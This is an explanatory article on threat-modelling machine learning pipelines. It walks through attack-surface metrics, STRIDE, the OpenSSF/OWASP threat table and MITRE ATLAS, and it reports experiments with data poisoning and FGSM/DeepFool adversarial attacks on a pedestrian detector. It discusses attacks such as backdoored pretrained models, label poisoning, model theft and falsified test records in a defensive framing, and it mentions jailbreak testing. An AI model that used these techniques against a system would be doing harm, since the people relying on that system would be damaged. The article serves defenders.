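# Assessing the attack surface of a machine learning pipeline stage by stage and choosing controls for each stage

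## The stages of a machine learning pipeline and what an attacker can reach

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An organisation collects data, trains the model, stores the result as a file and runs that file on a server. Engineers call this path a pipeline. A stage is a part of the pipeline with its own inputs, outputs and access rights. Four stages cover most pipelines: data, development, the model registry and deployment. Development includes experiments, training, and the automated building and testing of code and models. The model registry is a public or private store from which people and programs fetch finished models. Deployment consists of the servers and interfaces through which a model answers requests.

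Securing a pipeline requires looking at what an attacker could do at each stage, because a measure that protects one stage may do nothing at another. For example, a password on the server doesn't help if somebody altered the training data six months earlier.

### An example pipeline

A hypothetical company runs an online marketplace where buyers and sellers message each other through the site. Some sellers are swindlers, and the company wants to catch their scam messages before they arrive. It downloads a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, from a public model hub. It fine-tunes the classifier (trains it further) on its own past messages, stores the result in a private registry and serves it through an API, an interface that other programs call over a network. The chat software sends each message to the API and gets back "scam" or "harmless" with a score. A few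 partner sites pay to use the same API.

The data stage takes in old messages, along with labels from contractors who have read them, and produces a labelled dataset. The contractors and the company's engineers can write to the dataset. So can every user of the marketplace, since any message they send may become a training example. An attacker might want to read the private messages, or to get a certain kind of scam into the dataset labelled "harmless".

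The development stage uses that dataset, the downloaded model and many open-source packages to produce a fine-tuned model file. Data scientists and the automated build service have write access to this stage, and package maintainers have it indirectly. An attacker here could benefit from altering the training script or stealing the cloud credentials. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, lists notebooks (interactive documents in which data scientists run code) as a weak point because they often have broad permissions.

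The example has two registries, a public hub and a private registry. Anyone with an account can upload to the public hub, but only the build service and a few administrators should be able to write to the private registry. Each registry should return model files exactly as they were uploaded. An attacker would want to copy the company's model, replace it with another, or change the entry that marks a version as approved.

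The deployment stage takes in the approved model and a stream of messages, and outputs labels and scores. Operators can change the configuration, and users and partner sites can send any text they like. An attacker may want to steal the messages in transit or the model's behaviour, which a customer can copy by sending enough queries. A scammer wants to change how the model classifies his own message.

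Other sources divide the pipeline differently from the four stages used here. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early description of the attack surface as a data-processing pipeline, separates attacks on training, which alter or inject examples, from attacks at inference, when the finished model answers queries. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, uses nine stages. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, also has four phases, but with different boundaries (design, develop, deploy, operate).

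Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, propose that a new stage begins where the possible attackers, what they can reach or the terms of access change enough to alter the security concerns. Their four layers (data, model, distribution, application) correspond roughly to data, development, registry and deployment, and they divide these further into 32 stages. Their rule would split the marketplace's data stage in two, since strangers write the messages and paid contractors write the labels. They call the rule a heuristic, and they derived the stages from earlier literature, not from counts of attacks. They argue well against stopping at two phases: an analyst who groups the packaging, signing and storage of models together cannot tell where trust failed in the 2024 attacks through model files on Hugging Face, a public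 hub. The registry should be a separate stage here because the marketplace's pipeline starts with downloading a stranger's file.

### Attack surface, threat, control and attack path

A threat is a way in which an attacker could harm a named asset through a named entry point. For example, a seller could get his scams into the training set by sending them as ordinary messages. "Hackers" is not a threat because it names neither an asset nor an entry point. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a threat. An attack path is a sequence of steps, often across stages, in which each step makes the next one possible. For example, an attacker could use a data scientist's stolen password to get into the build service, then use that service to write to the registry and so control what the servers run, because they run whatever the registry marks as approved.

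The attack surface is the sum of the places where any of this can start or end. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps a glossary of security terms, and NIST's *attack surface* entry covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, made the idea precise. They place a system in an environment that consists of a user (the attacker), a shared data store and the other systems around it. The attack surface is then a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

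- M is the set of entry and exit points, the methods (pieces of code) that receive data from the environment or send data to it.
- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which outsiders connect.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: files, database records and other lasting items that the system reads or writes and the attacker can reach too.

The definition allows one comparison without numbers. If a new version of a system keeps everything the old one had and adds a method, the new version allows every potential attack that the old one did, and at least one more. Manadhata and Wing sketch a proof of this.

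Most comparisons are less clear-cut, so they weigh each item by the ratio of damage potential to attacker effort. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege with which the code runs, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must acquire. They measure the whole surface as three sums of these ratios, one each for methods, channels and data items. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, had already tried this on two mail servers. They gave a method 5 points of damage potential if it ran as root, the Unix account with full privileges, and 3 if it ran with an ordinary user's privilege. For effort, they gave 3 points if the attacker needed to log in and 1 if not.

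The same numbers apply to the marketplace's API method that receives a message. If the server process runs as root and the API accepts requests from anyone on the internet, the ratio is 5/1 = 5. Requiring a login lowers it to 5/3, about 1.7. Leaving the API open but running the process under an ordinary account lowers it to 3/1 = 3. Making both changes lowers it to 3/3 = 1. On these weights, requiring a login reduces the ratio more than lowering the privilege does.

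Manadhata and colleagues call the choice of values for access and privilege levels subjective. They tested how much it affects the score on two file-transfer servers with almost equal numbers of entry and exit points, 107 for ProFTPD and 109 for Wu-FTPD. When they set the access levels far apart and the privilege levels close together, ProFTPD had the smaller attack surface, 349.7 against 444.6. When they set the privilege levels far apart and the access levels moderately far apart, ProFTPD had the larger one, 1785.3 against 1672.1. For two mail servers, with 239 and 147 points, the ranking stayed the same under almost every choice of values. The score is therefore robust mostly where simply counting the points would give the same ranking.

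Machine learning adds another difficulty, because these measurements define damage potential as technical privilege, and a swindler who gets his messages into the training set gains none. The formal definition does cover this route, since the stored messages are persistent data that an outsider writes and the training script reads. But the 2007 values assign the same damage potential to every file, whether it is a log, a training set or a model file that can run code when loaded, such as a Python pickle file. The company would have to set its own values for these files.

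The marketplace also could not use the totals to decide whether its registry is more exposed than its API. Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems, such as two versions of one product, and they warn that a large surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. The marketplace can score its API before and after a change, but it needs another method to rank one stage against another, which is what a manager with a limited budget would most like to do.

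### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

Assessors have to find entry points before they can score them, and they usually do so with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's outside parties, processes and data stores and the flows between them. The version used at Microsoft, which Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe in *Threat Modeling*, adds dotted lines for trust boundaries, the borders between trusted and untrusted elements. In the marketplace's diagram, the users and the public hub are outside parties, the training job and the API server are processes, and the dataset and the private registry are data stores. One trust boundary runs between the hub and the training job, and another runs between the users and the API server.

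The analyst then goes through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, each of which violates a property the system should have.

| Threat type | Property it violates | Example in the marketplace's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger uploads a model to the hub under a name that resembles a known publisher's |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes labels in the dataset |
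| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An administrator swaps the approved model and can plausibly deny it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A partner site copies the model by collecting its answers |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long messages keeps the API from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A downloaded file runs code with the training job's permissions |

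In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, all six threat types apply to processes, tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to stores and flows, and spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. The API server, the registry, a single user and the flow of model files between the server and the registry therefore give 6 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 14 entries. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack writes that a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements. A diagram with 150 elements yields at least 300 entries, because each element has at least two.

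*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), which proposes a newer method, collects several complaints against STRIDE: the checklist is long, it has no built-in ranking, and the result is only as good as the diagram. Another complaint is that the six types leave out who the actor is and whether they had permission. This applies directly to the marketplace, where a contractor who takes a bribe to mark scams as harmless has permission to write labels.

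*STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation of the checklist, extends tampering to include the statistical contamination of training data. This helps, but naming a threat isn't enough to choose a control. An analyst who writes "tampering" beside the dataset may choose access lists and checksums, which work against an intruder who edits files but not against a user who contaminates the data through messages the company chooses to collect.

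Some threats don't belong to any single element. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that, in a trial on a test network for power-grid measurement, STRIDE was lightweight and effective for single components but could miss threats that arise only from their interaction. Hernan and colleagues say much the same about their own method, and add that threats often appear only when engineers join systems into larger ones, because this tends to break assumptions that each part relied on.

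Pipelines have many such connections between stages. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the build automation and can then push a poisoned model towards deployment, falsify the test records so that it seems to pass, turn off its output filters and suppress the alerts. They also point out that deployment feeds back into the data. In the marketplace, a scam that the classifier misses may later become a training example labelled "harmless".

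### Five steps, and how much of the work software can do

Assessing the pipeline takes five steps: inventory, threat lookup, scoring, choosing controls, and checking that the controls work. These are close to Shostack's four steps (diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and validation), but scoring is a separate step here because so much goes wrong in it.

The inventory lists the assets, entry points, flows and access rights of each stage. Software can do part of this work. Manadhata and colleagues used a program to trace which methods call which, but they first had to mark by hand where privileges and access rights change. They found no tool that could identify indirect entry points automatically, so their totals are too low. Language models can now read a company's documents and draft much of the inventory. Beyer expects them to speed up the work, and warns that careless use produces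 assumptions about the architecture that are plausible but unsupported. Someone who knows the company still has to add flows that the documents omit, such as contractors sending in their labels by e-mail.

Threat lookup is the step that software can do alone if the inventory is correct. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* describes a tool that suggests threats based on component types and the flows between components. If a diagram includes a web API that receives data from outside, the tool lists injection, authentication bypass and poor input validation as threats.

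Scores calculated by software still depend on weights that people choose, which is easy to forget. Microsoft once added a rating scheme called DREAD to its threat-modelling method. According to Shostack, DREAD produced numbers without defined scales and made a judgement look like an algorithm.

RAND ranks the controls in its lists by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, but offers the ranking only as a starting point because organisations differ. It deliberately repeats the same families of controls across phases, because controlling access to a training cluster takes different work from controlling access to a public API. Shostack prefers to redesign first, then to use a standard control, then to devise a special one, and failing those, to accept the risk, which no program can do on a company's behalf.

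Software can run the tests, but a person has to decide whether they match the threats on the list. *STRIDE-AI* prescribes two testing tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates altered inputs meant to fool a model, and Garak sends known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to a running model. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is relevant to the marketplace's classifier and Garak mostly is not, but neither tool would detect that a contractor had been bribed.

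Hernan and colleagues admit that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and Shostack lists the problem among his open research questions. Documented attacks and measured tests of tools allow a rougher check of whether a stage-by-stage assessment finds the right threats and leads to the right controls. An assessment can fail by missing a threat or by pairing it with a control that would not stop it.

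## Mapping threats to stages by hand: the OpenSSF table and a pedestrian detector

An analyst can start from a published list of threats and decide at which stages of the pipeline each one could happen. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, an August 2025 white paper from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), does this for machine learning pipelines in general. It uses the 2023 Machine Learning Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free guidance on software security. The paper extends an earlier one that the telecoms company Ericsson donated.

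### Ten threats at nine stages

OpenSSF divides the pipeline into planning, data engineering, experimentation, pipeline development and testing, continuous integration, continuous deployment, continuous training, serving, and monitoring. Continuous integration automatically builds and tests code, continuous deployment automatically releases pipelines and models, and continuous training automatically retrains models on new data. OpenSSF assigns all ten threats to planning because a bad design can allow any of them. The table shows where OpenSSF places each threat among the other eight stages.

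| OWASP threat | What the attacker does | Stages besides planning |
|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | Crafts an input that the model misreads | Serving, monitoring |
| ML02 Data poisoning | Alters training data or labels | Data engineering, pipeline development, continuous training, monitoring |
| ML03 Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's answers | Serving |
| ML04 Membership inference | Works out whether a person's record was in the training data | Serving |
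| ML05 Model theft | Copies the model | Serving |
| ML06 Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a component such as a package or model file | All except monitoring |
| ML07 Transfer-learning attack | Plants a backdoor in a model that others will fine-tune | Experimentation |
| ML08 Model skewing | Feeds in data that doesn't represent real conditions | Data engineering, continuous training, monitoring |
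| ML09 Output integrity attack | Corrupts or blocks the model's answers | Serving, monitoring |
| ML10 Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters or the code that trains it | Experimentation, pipeline development, continuous deployment, continuous training |

The eight stages other than planning have 26 entries, seven of which are supply-chain attacks. Counting planning, supply-chain attacks appear at every stage except monitoring, so knowing that a threat is of this type does little to identify its stage. Four other threats are much more informative because, outside planning, each appears at only one stage. Model inversion, membership inference and model theft appear at serving, and the transfer-learning attack appears at experimentation. Data poisoning and model poisoning each appear at four of the eight stages, so knowing that a threat is one of these types rules out half of them.

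The only threat listed for continuous integration is supply-chain attack, which is also listed for other stages. Continuous training has all the threats listed for data engineering and pipeline development and no others, which makes sense because OpenSSF describes it as a repeat of earlier stages with new data.

The supply-chain label covers attacks that have little in common. In OpenSSF's example for data engineering, an attacker, often an insider, edits a configuration file so that an even split between two data sources becomes 70/30 in favour of the less trustworthy one. No data item changes, so the usual data checks may not detect the attack. In experimentation, a data scientist installs a tampered plotting package that sends the training data to an attacker. In continuous integration, the build system fetches a malicious package from a public registry because its name resembles that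 of an internal package, an attack called dependency confusion. In serving, an insider replaces the verified model with another just before release.

Requiring a second person to approve configuration changes would help against the altered split, a fixed list of approved packages would help against dependency confusion, and a signature check would help against the swapped model. None of these controls could replace another, so the marketplace's analyst should write down who could change which component at a stage instead of just writing "supply chain" beside it.

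Some of the placements are doubtful. OpenSSF puts model theft only at serving, where an attacker queries the API and rebuilds the model from its answers. But a thief with read access to the marketplace's private registry can copy the model file. The same paper recommends encrypting trained models during experimentation because they are intellectual property, so OpenSSF evidently expects theft there too. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force team in which attackers with valid credentials could steal models and training data from the development platforms Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. A company that followed the table literally would limit API queries but might leave the registry readable to every employee.

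The nine stages don't include the registry. OpenSSF describes a tampered model on a public hub in the experimentation stage and a swapped model in a private repository in the continuous deployment stage. Both descriptions are good, but the person who administers the marketplace's registry would have to look for them among the duties of data scientists and release engineers.

The OWASP list also has no entry for a stolen password. This is reasonable for a list of attacks on machine learning, and OpenSSF does recommend strict access control. However, an intruder with a data scientist's password could carry out several of the ten attacks, and an analyst who works only from the list would miss the password theft that made them possible.

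OpenSSF places threats at the stages where it thinks they are most likely to appear. It gives no incident counts, so the table is a set of expert judgements. It works well as a checklist for a first draft, and the attack examples that come with it are more useful than the labels.

### Tools for each stage

OpenSSF also lists security measures and free tools for each stage. The selection below leaves out most tools that appear at nearly every stage.

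| Stage | Main measures | Some of the tools listed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Threat modelling | Threat Dragon, Syft |
| Data engineering | Data validation, versioning, tracking of origins | Great Expectations, Deequ, DVC |
| Experimentation | Model version control, detection of poisoned data | MLflow, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, NB Defense |
| Pipeline development | Reproducibility, pipeline tests | Giskard, AFL++ |
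| Continuous integration | Code analysis, dependency scanning | ModelScan, Grype, Dependency-Track |
| Continuous deployment | Checks on model files, secure package sources | Argo CD, Bandit |
| Continuous training | Data validation, drift detection | Evidently, WhyLogs, TensorFlow Privacy |
| Serving | Input validation, access control, output filtering | Garak, LLM Guard, TextAttack, Foolbox |
| Monitoring | Drift and anomaly detection | Evidently, WhyLogs |

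OpenSSF's own tools recur across the stages. SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built, appears at all nine. GUAC, a database that traces which components went into which product, appears at eight, and Sigstore, which signs files, appears at six. All three deal mainly with the supply chain, so they are no more useful than the supply-chain threat for distinguishing stages. Most of the tools that suit a particular stage come from other projects. For example, Great Expectations checks incoming data against rules, and Foolbox generates inputs that might fool a model.

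OpenSSF connects stages to threats in one table and stages to tools in another. Its text links a few tools to threats, such as Syft to supply-chain attacks and Foolbox to manipulated inputs, but no table matches each threat with the tools against it. This gap matters for membership inference, which OpenSSF lists at serving, where the attacker sends the queries. For serving it recommends monitoring and a limit on the number of requests, which slow the attacker down. The listed tool that deals with the cause is TensorFlow Privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. OpenSSF correctly puts it under continuous training, because the protection has to be applied while the model is learning, but an analyst who read only the serving row would miss it. A threat list therefore needs one column for the stage where the attack happens and another for the stage where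 the control has to act.

The opposite problem arises with ModelScan, which looks for malicious code in model files. OpenSSF lists it only at continuous integration, but in the marketplace's pipeline, a data scientist downloads the classifier from the public hub and loads it during experimentation. If the file runs code on loading, that code will have run before the scanner checks the file. The company should therefore scan the file on download, before anyone loads it. OpenSSF's table also leaves the signing tool Sigstore out of experimentation, although in the text OpenSSF recommends signing models at that stage.

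OpenSSF describes several limits of current tools. Ordinary code scanners can catch a dangerous function call, but they aren't specific to machine learning, and a typical set of rules may not flag an unsafe way of saving a model. Dependency scanners don't examine model weights or the origins of training data. Current methods of explaining a model's decisions are poor at revealing backdoors. OpenSSF writes that the only defences against many attacks on models are probabilistic, which is a serious weakness against an attacker who can try many times.

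Someone could lie about a model's test score or make a mistake, so OpenSSF proposes running the pre-release test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that outsiders can't tamper with. The environment produces a signed statement linking the model, the test dataset and the score, and the release system accepts only models whose signed score is high enough. OpenSSF points out that the dataset has to cover most of the situations the model will encounter. A model with a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could still pass.

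### Following the attacker through MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is ordered differently. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, developed it with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and others, and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has two levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in an attack, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing.

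*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve ATLAS tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, access to the model, execution, persistence, defence evasion, discovery, collection, attack staging, exfiltration and impact. These follow the attacker's progress, and several can occur at one pipeline stage. An attacker who phishes a marketplace employee, finds the registry and copies the model has used at least initial access, discovery and exfiltration. ATLAS is therefore better than the OWASP list at describing attack paths, but someone still has to decide where in the company's pipeline each technique could be used.

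*Towards Secure MLOps* attempts this with three groups of phases, which it defines by the assets an attacker would find in each:

- Design and Setup contains accounts, access rights, stored passwords and keys, code repositories and the configuration of the infrastructure.
- Model Development and Evaluation contains data pipelines, labelling tools, notebooks, training jobs and model registries.
- Operations contains APIs, live data stores, monitoring and the automated release system.

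The survey then goes through ATLAS techniques group by group and links them to incidents or exercises. Phishing, stolen credentials and privilege escalation fall under Design and Setup, so the stolen password that the OWASP list omits belongs there. The survey emphasises that access decisions in Design and Setup determine which attacks are feasible later. But it has the same problem with registries as OpenSSF, because it puts general registries for software artifacts in Design and Setup and model registries in Model Development, although the same intruder might attack both.

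The survey's examples include both real attacks and demonstrations by researchers and red teams. In the PyTorch dependency confusion incident, attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, and routine updates installed it on users' machines. In the ShadowRay case, attackers exploited inadequate authentication in Ray, a framework for distributed computing, to take over computing resources. The compromise of Microsoft's Azure machine learning services, in which the intruders went from ordinary user to administrator and stole training data, was a red-team exercise, an attack that defenders stage to find weaknesses. Researchers also showed that altered files could get past malware detectors. Some criminals attack a model's decisions, and the survey mentions people who got past identity checks. An assessor should record for each threat whether anyone has carried it out against an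 unwilling victim, because a demonstration shows only that an attack is possible.

Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 distinct threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of cases in which AI systems failed or caused harm) and 55 (59%) from peer-reviewed literature. They call the 26 ATLAS cases real-world incidents, but ATLAS also includes exercises, so the number of threats with a real victim is probably below 38, the total from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract attack techniques and lifecycle stages from more than 300 articles. This let them cover a lot of literature, but some of the stage labels may be guesses.

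Foundjem and colleagues' counts are not a good guide to which stage needs protection most. In their introduction, they name testing, inference, training and data collection as the most targeted phases. In their abstract, they say the dominant techniques fall disproportionately on pretraining (the first, general training of a large model) and inference. The two statements may be based on counts of different things, but a manager would draw different conclusions from them. The choice of stages also affects the result. Foundjem and colleagues start with 19 lifecycle stages, including packaging and registration, and merge them into five for their analysis: data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning, alignment with human feedback, and deployment. Neither testing nor the registry is a separate phase in the merged list.

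A more basic problem with counting threats in the literature is that researchers publish on attacks that are new and technically interesting, while criminals prefer attacks that take little money or effort. Tampered packages may therefore harm many people but appear in far fewer papers than subtle attacks on a model's decision boundary, which may have no victims. The marketplace can use the counts to help check that its list is complete, but not to decide how likely each threat is.

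### A pedestrian detector in 96 cells

General tables leave out the details of any one system. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyze by hand a program that finds pedestrians in street images for self-driving cars. They draw a data flow diagram with 16 elements: two outside parties (the source of images and the supplier of pretrained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. They then apply all six STRIDE threat types to every element.

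Each of the 16 × 6 = 96 cells gets a letter for likelihood and a colour for the severity of damage. Zhang and colleagues describe the rating as a joint effort in which a security engineer judged likelihood from known attack patterns, a solution architect judged the impact, and a machine learning operations engineer estimated the consequences for the running system. Many elements have identical likelihood ratings, so the matrix fits into nine rows.

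| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Supplier of pretrained models | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Feature extraction; automatic labelling | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
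| Deployment | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Incoming flow of images | High | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Five other data flows | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Last data flow | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Three data stores | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

Of the 96 cells, the team rated six high, 42 medium and 48 low. The six high ratings reflect two main concerns. Four are for spoofing and tampering at the source of images and in the incoming flow, and they all involve much the same event, in which somebody gets a harmful image into the system. The other two are for denial of service.

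The matrix is also larger than it needs to be. The scheme of Hernan and colleagues assigns only some STRIDE types to each kind of element, and would produce 58 cells for the same diagram. Zhang and colleagues provide a code for "not applicable" but never use it. Two of their six high ratings, for tampering with an outside party and for spoofing a data flow, are in cells that Hernan and colleagues' scheme leaves out. Removing these two cells would lose nothing, because the neighbouring cells cover the same harmful images. Tampering is rated medium for 14 of the 16 elements, so the column gives little help in deciding which of those 14 to protect first.

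Zhang and colleagues then choose ten controls, which they group under six security goals:

- Confidentiality: encryption and access control.
- Integrity: adversarial training, input validation, and checksums with digital signatures.
- Availability: backup components and protection against denial of service.
- Authentication: login with more than one factor.
- Authorization: rules on what each role may do.
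- Accountability: logs and monitoring.

The six goals correspond to the six properties that STRIDE threats violate, so each threat type gets at least one control whatever its rating. Elevation of privilege, for example, gets one despite having no high rating. A team could have written nearly the same list without filling in the matrix, and most of the controls would suit an online shop just as well. The clearest exception is adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so it learns to resist them. This choice depended more on a test than on a rating. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team made it after a data scientist demonstrated that a known attack worked on the detector.

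### What the attacks did to the detector

The experiments cover two threats, data poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model err). Zhang and colleagues used CityPersons, a public dataset of street scenes from 27 cities with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. They ran three attacks:

- For poisoning, they moved the labelled centre of a pedestrian to some other object, such as a tree or a streetlight, with a probability of 10% per label.
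- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image s in the direction that increases the model's error L. The altered image is s + ε · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the image and ε, here 0.03, limits the change.
- DeepFool searches step by step for the smallest change r that makes the model err, and then goes slightly further. The altered image is x + (1 + ξ) · r, with ξ = 0.03.

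The results below are log-average miss rates for pedestrians who are more than 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to find. It depends on how many false alarms one tolerates, so the log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine levels between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image, and a lower value is better. The defended detector combined four methods: adversarial training, early stopping (ending training when results on separate data stop improving), CutMix (pasting pieces of training images into one another) and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

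| Condition | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences help against these attacks. They cut the miss rate by more than half under FGSM, and from 61.4% to 22.8% under FGSM and DeepFool together. When Zhang and colleagues compared the full combination of defences with its components, the combination usually did best. With 15% of labels poisoned, for example, it had a miss rate of about 22%, against 30% for early stopping with adversarial training, 35% for CutMix and 40% for distillation. But early stopping with adversarial training sometimes matched or beat the full combination. Those two may provide most of the benefit,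 so a team with little time could try them first.

Zhang and colleagues give one value per condition, without the spread across repeated runs, so some of the differences may be noise. For small pedestrians, for example, the undefended detector missed 42.8% under FGSM alone but only 38.9% under FGSM and poisoning together, and poisoning would not be expected to make a detector more robust. FGSM is also a fairly easy test, because it takes a single step and the adversarial training used a stronger attack with many steps. The test allowed larger changes than the training had (0.03 against 0.02), but a determined attacker would use the stronger method too.

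The experiments leave most of the assessment untested, including encryption, access control, signatures, backups, logins and logs. Zhang and colleagues count CutMix and early stopping as input validation, which they define as detecting and rejecting bad data before the system processes it, but neither method rejects data. The experiments also include no attack through a backdoored pretrained model, although this is one of the threats in the analysis and the one most relevant to the marketplace. The results support adversarial training and the methods tested with it against three attacks, but they can't show that the whole framework works.

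Even on clean images, the defences raise the miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4%, or about 15 more missed pedestrians in every thousand. They also raise the average processing time on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds. Security monitoring uses another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12–15% more processor time.

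Stronger adversarial training takes longer and leaves the detector with a much higher miss rate. In a separate comparison of training runs, the undefended detector settled at a miss rate of 11.3% after 290 passes through the data. With a training budget of 0.02 (the limit on how much the altered training images may differ from the originals), the detector settled at 16.35% after 320 passes, and with a budget of 0.04, it settled at 23.65% after 450. The last figure is slightly worse than the undefended detector's miss rate under poisoning in the main experiment, so at that budget the defence did about as much damage as the attack.

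Zhang and colleagues also propose a release rule: a model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under FGSM and DeepFool at strengths up to 0.03. They don't define performance, and the result depends on the definition. If performance means the share of pedestrians found, the defended detector passes easily under FGSM, because its share falls only from 88.6% to 85.1%, which is 96% of the baseline. If the rule means that misses may grow by at most 25%, the same detector fails, because its misses grow by 31%. A company that adopts such a rule should include the formula for performance.

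### How far to trust the ratings

The text and the matrix are inconsistent about adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues write that the deployment process faces a high risk from them, but the matrix rates tampering at deployment as only medium. The one high rating at deployment is for denial of service. Tampering is rated high at the source of images and in the incoming flow.

One charitable explanation is that the letters stand for likelihood alone, so a medium likelihood combined with severe damage could still amount to a high risk. Another is that the team recorded the attack where the image enters, while the text describes it where the harm occurs. Both conventions are sensible, but Zhang and colleagues don't state which one they follow. They also describe the third process as training in one passage and as part of inference in another.

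This matters because people use such a matrix to decide where to spend money. A manager who looks at the deployment row would buy protection against denial of service instead of the robustness tests they would choose after reading the text. A program that generates threats from a diagram would at least apply the same convention everywhere, though the convention could be a bad one.

Ratings of high, medium and low are also too vague for the decision they are meant to support, but the miss rates allow a rough calculation. The defences add 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate on clean images and remove 20.7 points on images altered with FGSM. If a share p of all images is under attack, the defences reduce the average miss rate only when 20.7p > 1.5(1 − p), or when p is above about 7%. Against poisoning they remove 8.9 points, so they help on average only if the chance that someone has poisoned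 the training set to this degree is above about 14%.

It seems very unlikely that 7% of the images a car's detector processes are under attack. On this calculation, the defended detector would miss more pedestrians in ordinary use than the undefended one, despite the high ratings. A manufacturer may still reasonably accept more ordinary misses to prevent deliberate ones, because an attacker can choose the moment when a miss will kill someone. That decision depends on how the manufacturer weighs deliberate harm against accidents, which an H in the table doesn't show.

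Workshops are still worth holding because participants know things that no published list contains. They would produce better ratings if the team wrote four things beside each rating: where the attack enters, where it does harm, what access the attacker needs, and a range for the probability over a stated period. The marketplace's team might write that a scam message enters through the chat, does harm when the company retrains the classifier, needs only a free account, and is almost certain within a month. A colleague who disagreed with the rating would then know which part to dispute.

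## Generating the threat list automatically from a description of the pipeline

A workshop like the one for the pedestrian detector takes several experts' time, and its results go out of date as soon as somebody adds a data source or a server. Software could regenerate the threat list whenever the pipeline description changes. One way is to have a language model generate the list from the description. Another is to write facts about the pipeline and rules about attacks into a logic program, which then computes what an attacker could reach.

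### Asking a language model about each data flow

Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PriMod4AI*, use language models to list privacy threats and assign each one to a phase of the AI lifecycle. Their system, PriMod4AI, works in four steps:

1. **Input.** It takes a data flow diagram as a set of structured records, one per flow. Each record gives the source, the destination, the type of data, whether the data is sensitive, and the lifecycle phase.
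2. **Retrieval.** For each flow, a program searches two collections of known threats and picks the seven passages closest in meaning to the flow's description. One collection contains LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE with seven categories: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. The other contains attacks on models, such as membership inference, from about 30 publications.
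3. **Generation.** The program puts the record and the passages into a prompt and asks a language model which threats are logically possible for this flow.
4. **Output.** The model returns a name, a justification, a LINDDUN category and a lifecycle phase for each threat, and states which collection it came from.

For the marketplace, one record would describe the flow of private messages from users to the dataset. From that record, the model might generate threats such as someone linking several messages to one person, or users not knowing that the company trains a classifier on what they write.

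Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI with two openly available models, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, on a face authentication system with eight data flows and a self-driving system with 14. They had no threat list from human experts to compare the results with, so they used the output of PILLAR, an earlier tool that applies LINDDUN with a language model, in this case GPT-4 Turbo. PILLAR suggested threats in all seven LINDDUN categories for every flow, and a human analyst removed the irrelevant ones before the comparison.

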